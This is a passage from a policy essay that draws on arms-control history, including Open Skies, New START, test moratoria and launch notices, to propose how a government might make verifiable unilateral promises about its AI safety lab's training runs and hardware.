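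Warnings from an AI lab could be more useful than military ones, because it is harder for a rival to see inside a data centre than to photograph a column of tanks. If a lab had published every run for five years and then stopped, its rival would have good reason to investigate. The warning would be most useful if the lab's breakout time was long. The government could also remove some excuses in advance, for example by agreeing to give observers live camera pictures and power readings if an epidemic or a security alert keeps them out.

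### Open Skies and New START

Under the Open Skies Treaty, which came into force in 2002, members made more than 1,500 observation flights over one another's territory. The United States left in November 2020 after complaining about Russian limits on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. Russia, which could no longer fly over the United States, left in December 2021 because it feared that America's allies would keep giving Washington photographs from their flights over Russia. The remaining members still use the treaty, but it no longer covers the two countries it was mainly about. The United States could give up the flights more easily than many of its allies because it had excellent satellites, and a state with good intelligence of its own has less reason to preserve a measure that gives every member access.

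The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, lasted longer. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. According to the US State Department, the two countries carried out 328 inspections in all and sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about their forces.

The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, arguing that Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while they were helping Ukraine to defeat it. Russia also stopped exchanging data but promised to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The United States then withheld much of its own data. Both governments said they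 were still observing the limits, but neither could properly check whether the other was.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two sides had already used. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, and China refused. Negotiators reportedly discussed observing the limits informally for six months, though a Kremlin spokesman rejected anything informal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, a senior US arms-control official, defended the decision to let the treaty expire by pointing to China's build-up and to Russia's tactical weapons, which New START did not cover. Gorbachev had offered in 1991 to put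 these weapons under a verifiable treaty.

In March 2026 the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich wrote, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, that Russia still seemed to be keeping to the old limits to some extent. By August, a source told *Kommersant* that there was no dialogue on the subject and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks (Hilotin, *'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026). They did not agree on a replacement for New START, and officials had played down hopes of a major deal beforehand (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026).

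### Do these measures reduce tension?

Relations between Washington and Moscow improved in the late 1980s while the two sides were adopting many new confidence-building measures, and both relations and the measures declined after 2014. Governments are more willing to adopt such measures when relations are already improving, and this selection problem makes it hard to know how much the measures contributed to the improvement.

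Comparing rivals that adopt confidence-building measures with those that don't can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rival states and the measures have no effect. Relations are improving in 50 pairs, each with a 10% chance of a serious crisis in the next ten years, and 40 of these pairs adopt the measures. The other 50 pairs are hostile, each with a 40% chance of a crisis, and only five adopt the measures. On average, 6 of the 45 pairs with measures will have a crisis (13%), compared with 19 of the 55 pairs without them (35%). Anyone who looked only at those percentages would conclude that the measures prevented more than 60% of crises.

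The bias can also go the other way, because a frightening crisis may lead governments to adopt measures they had ignored. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. A study comparing such pairs of rivals with calmer ones might wrongly conclude that hotlines cause trouble.

Researchers have collected the data for better comparisons. The University of Tübingen's *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures* covers 303 treaties and international organisations among rival states from 1945 to 2006. According to the university's *CBM Dataset Manual*, it has 5,959 entries, one for each year of each of 125 rivalries. The researchers scored each measure by how effective they expected it to be, so the scores are not evidence that the measures worked. The dataset also includes only measures that both sides adopted, so it can't show whether acting alone does any good.

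Some of the best evidence comes from ceasefires. In 2003 Virginia Page Fortna published a study of how long peace lasted after wars between states. Stronger agreements went with longer peace, even after she accounted for other influences, such as how decisively one side had won and how destructive the war had been. The terms that helped included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes. Her results suggest that agreements can do more than reflect good relations, but most of these measures physically separate armies or bring in outsiders, which a published list of training runs does not do.

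George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments obey most treaties because most treaties require little that the governments would not have done anyway. The 1991 cuts fit this argument fairly well. Both countries carried out many of them at once, but they had little further use for many of the weapons.

Bidgood and Revill similarly think, based on their cases, that a rival needs a fair amount of existing trust to interpret a unilateral gesture correctly, although they warn that three cases, all American or Soviet, can't prove a general rule. In their third case, President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks and invited the Soviet health minister to a converted weapons site. A Russian expert later said the Soviet military of the time would not have believed the Americans whatever they did. The renunciation nevertheless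 helped diplomats agree on the Biological Weapons Convention within three years.

*Confidence-building measures*, a Stanford dissertation, distinguishes measures that reveal what a state wants from those that show that a particular action is not hostile. The second kind requires a rival to accept much less. Russia could believe an American notice that an upcoming missile launch was a test and still be convinced that the United States was its enemy. The research so far gives a government more reason to hope that notices will prevent a false alarm than that they will change a hostile rival's mind.

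### Which promises lasted

The table includes two simpler arrangements that have outlasted most of the others.

| Promise | Could the other side see a breach? | Did the other side do the same? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | Yes, with seismometers | No | Ended after 19 months |
| Notices of long-range missile launches, 1988 | Yes, with satellites and radar | Yes | Russia said it would continue them after suspending New START in 2023 |
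| Tactical nuclear cuts, 1991 | Not once the warheads were in storage | Yes | In dispute since at least 2004 |
| Indian and Pakistani lists of nuclear sites, first exchanged in 1992 | Partly, with satellites | Yes | Exchanged every January through wars and crises |
| New START limits, 2011 | Yes, until inspections stopped | Yes | Expired in 2026 |

The Soviet moratorium was easy to monitor, but no other country matched it, and the Soviet military grew tired of watching the Americans test. The 1991 cuts were reciprocal but included no way to settle disputes. The launch notices and the South Asian lists are also reciprocal, and they cover things that the other side can largely see for itself. They demand very little of either side, so their survival is consistent with the argument by Downs and his colleagues that states tend to keep undemanding agreements.

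Routine probably also helps promises last. The United States and Russia send launch notices through permanent offices staffed day and night, so a missing message is more likely to be a decision than an oversight, and someone is there to ask about it. India and Pakistan exchange their lists on a fixed date, so neither has to decide each year whether relations are good enough. The lists are part of an agreement not to attack the listed sites, a promise that a government afraid of sabotage might also want for its safety lab.

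A promise can spread without a treaty when others can observe whether it is kept. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct tests that destroy satellites with missiles launched from the ground. Such tests scatter debris that anyone with good radar can track. The UN General Assembly took up the idea in December of that year, and by 2025 Italy was proposing a legally binding version. Sarah Erickson, who describes the case in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, suggests repeated UN resolutions and regular reporting to make the commitment last.

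### Which promises the lab should make first

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for reducing tension between hostile states. One state announces a series of small concessions, carries them out on schedule whatever the other does at first, and invites the other to reciprocate. It takes larger steps only if the other does so. No step may leave the first state unable to defend itself. A government could apply this method to its safety lab by first publishing notices, then capping the lab's hardware, and finally admitting observers from the rival state.

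A step is worth taking if

a + p × m > c

where a is the benefit if the rival does nothing, m is the extra benefit if it responds in kind, p is the chance that it will, and c is the cost. The last column of the table gives the smallest p at which each step breaks even, which is (c − a) ÷ m. All the values are invented.

| Step | Benefit alone (a) | Extra benefit if matched (m) | Cost (c) | Chance of a match needed |
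|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish notices | 2 | 3 | 1 | None |
| Cap hardware tightly | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% |
| Admit the rival's observers | 1 | 8 | 6 | 63% |

A flat refusal might lower the government's estimate of p to 10%. The government should then keep publishing notices but hold back from the other two steps.

Notices are useful even when the rival publishes nothing, because the public can still hold the lab to its promises and future inspectors can check the record. The government should commit to issuing them for a fixed period, perhaps three years, so that the first unfriendly reply from Beijing doesn't end them. At first, it needs to ask only for an office that will receive the notices and send back questions. If Chinese officials leaked the confidential parts, the government could stop sending those and keep issuing the public parts.

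The decision on a hardware cap is less clear-cut. A loose cap, set at roughly the number of chips the lab's research needs, would barely restrict the lab and is worth keeping even if the rival offers nothing in return. It also makes the lab's growth predictable, which Rabia Akhtar, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's annex, considers a main benefit of unilateral steps between India and Pakistan. A tight cap that makes researchers give up important experiments makes sense only if the rival reciprocates, for example by declaring the chips in its own state laboratories. In either case, the government should review the cap on dates it chooses. A promise to keep it "until China's next large run" would repeat Gorbachev's mistake. Training runs are also much harder to detect than nuclear explosions, so the two governments might not even agree on whether the condition had been met.

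The sequence should stop before resident observers and searches of training tasks unless the rival offers the same access to a comparable lab. A government can lift a cap that turns out badly, but it can't undo what foreign officials have learned inside its lab. Domestic critics would also find it easy to attack a policy that let Chinese inspectors into an American lab while China kept Americans out of its own. The government could still invite a neutral body to count the chips, or arrange a single visit like the one American scientists made to Sary Shagan.

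A rival without a comparable lab can't reciprocate exactly, but it might declare the large training runs that its government funds at companies and universities. The first government should say in advance what it would accept in return, because otherwise each side can dismiss the other's offer as too small. It should also allow time, since nearly two and a half years passed between Nixon's renunciation and the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention.

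### How a government should leave

Any of these promises may end, and a good exit clause gives the rival time to find out why. New START required three months' notice of withdrawal, and Open Skies required six. Russia avoided giving notice under New START in 2023 by suspending its participation, which the treaty did not provide for. It had done the same with the main treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007. The Iran nuclear deal ended gradually, as Iran abandoned one limit after another without formally leaving.

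The rules for a safety lab should therefore treat a suspension, or the refusal of an agreed inspection, as the start of the notice period. During that period the lab would keep publishing notices, the observers would stay, and the government would order no extra chips. If the government sent the observers home on the first day, the rival would lose its means of checking, as American scientists did when they had to switch off their instruments in 1987.

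The notice period should last at least six months, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. But a government that could take over commercial chips might be ready within days, and in that case a rival would get only as much warning as the government chose to give.

The promise should also continue by default. New START could not continue beyond February 2026 without a new agreement, so the two governments could let it lapse by failing to negotiate one. A cap on a safety lab could instead stay in force until the government gives notice of a change, with written reasons and a start date for the new limit.
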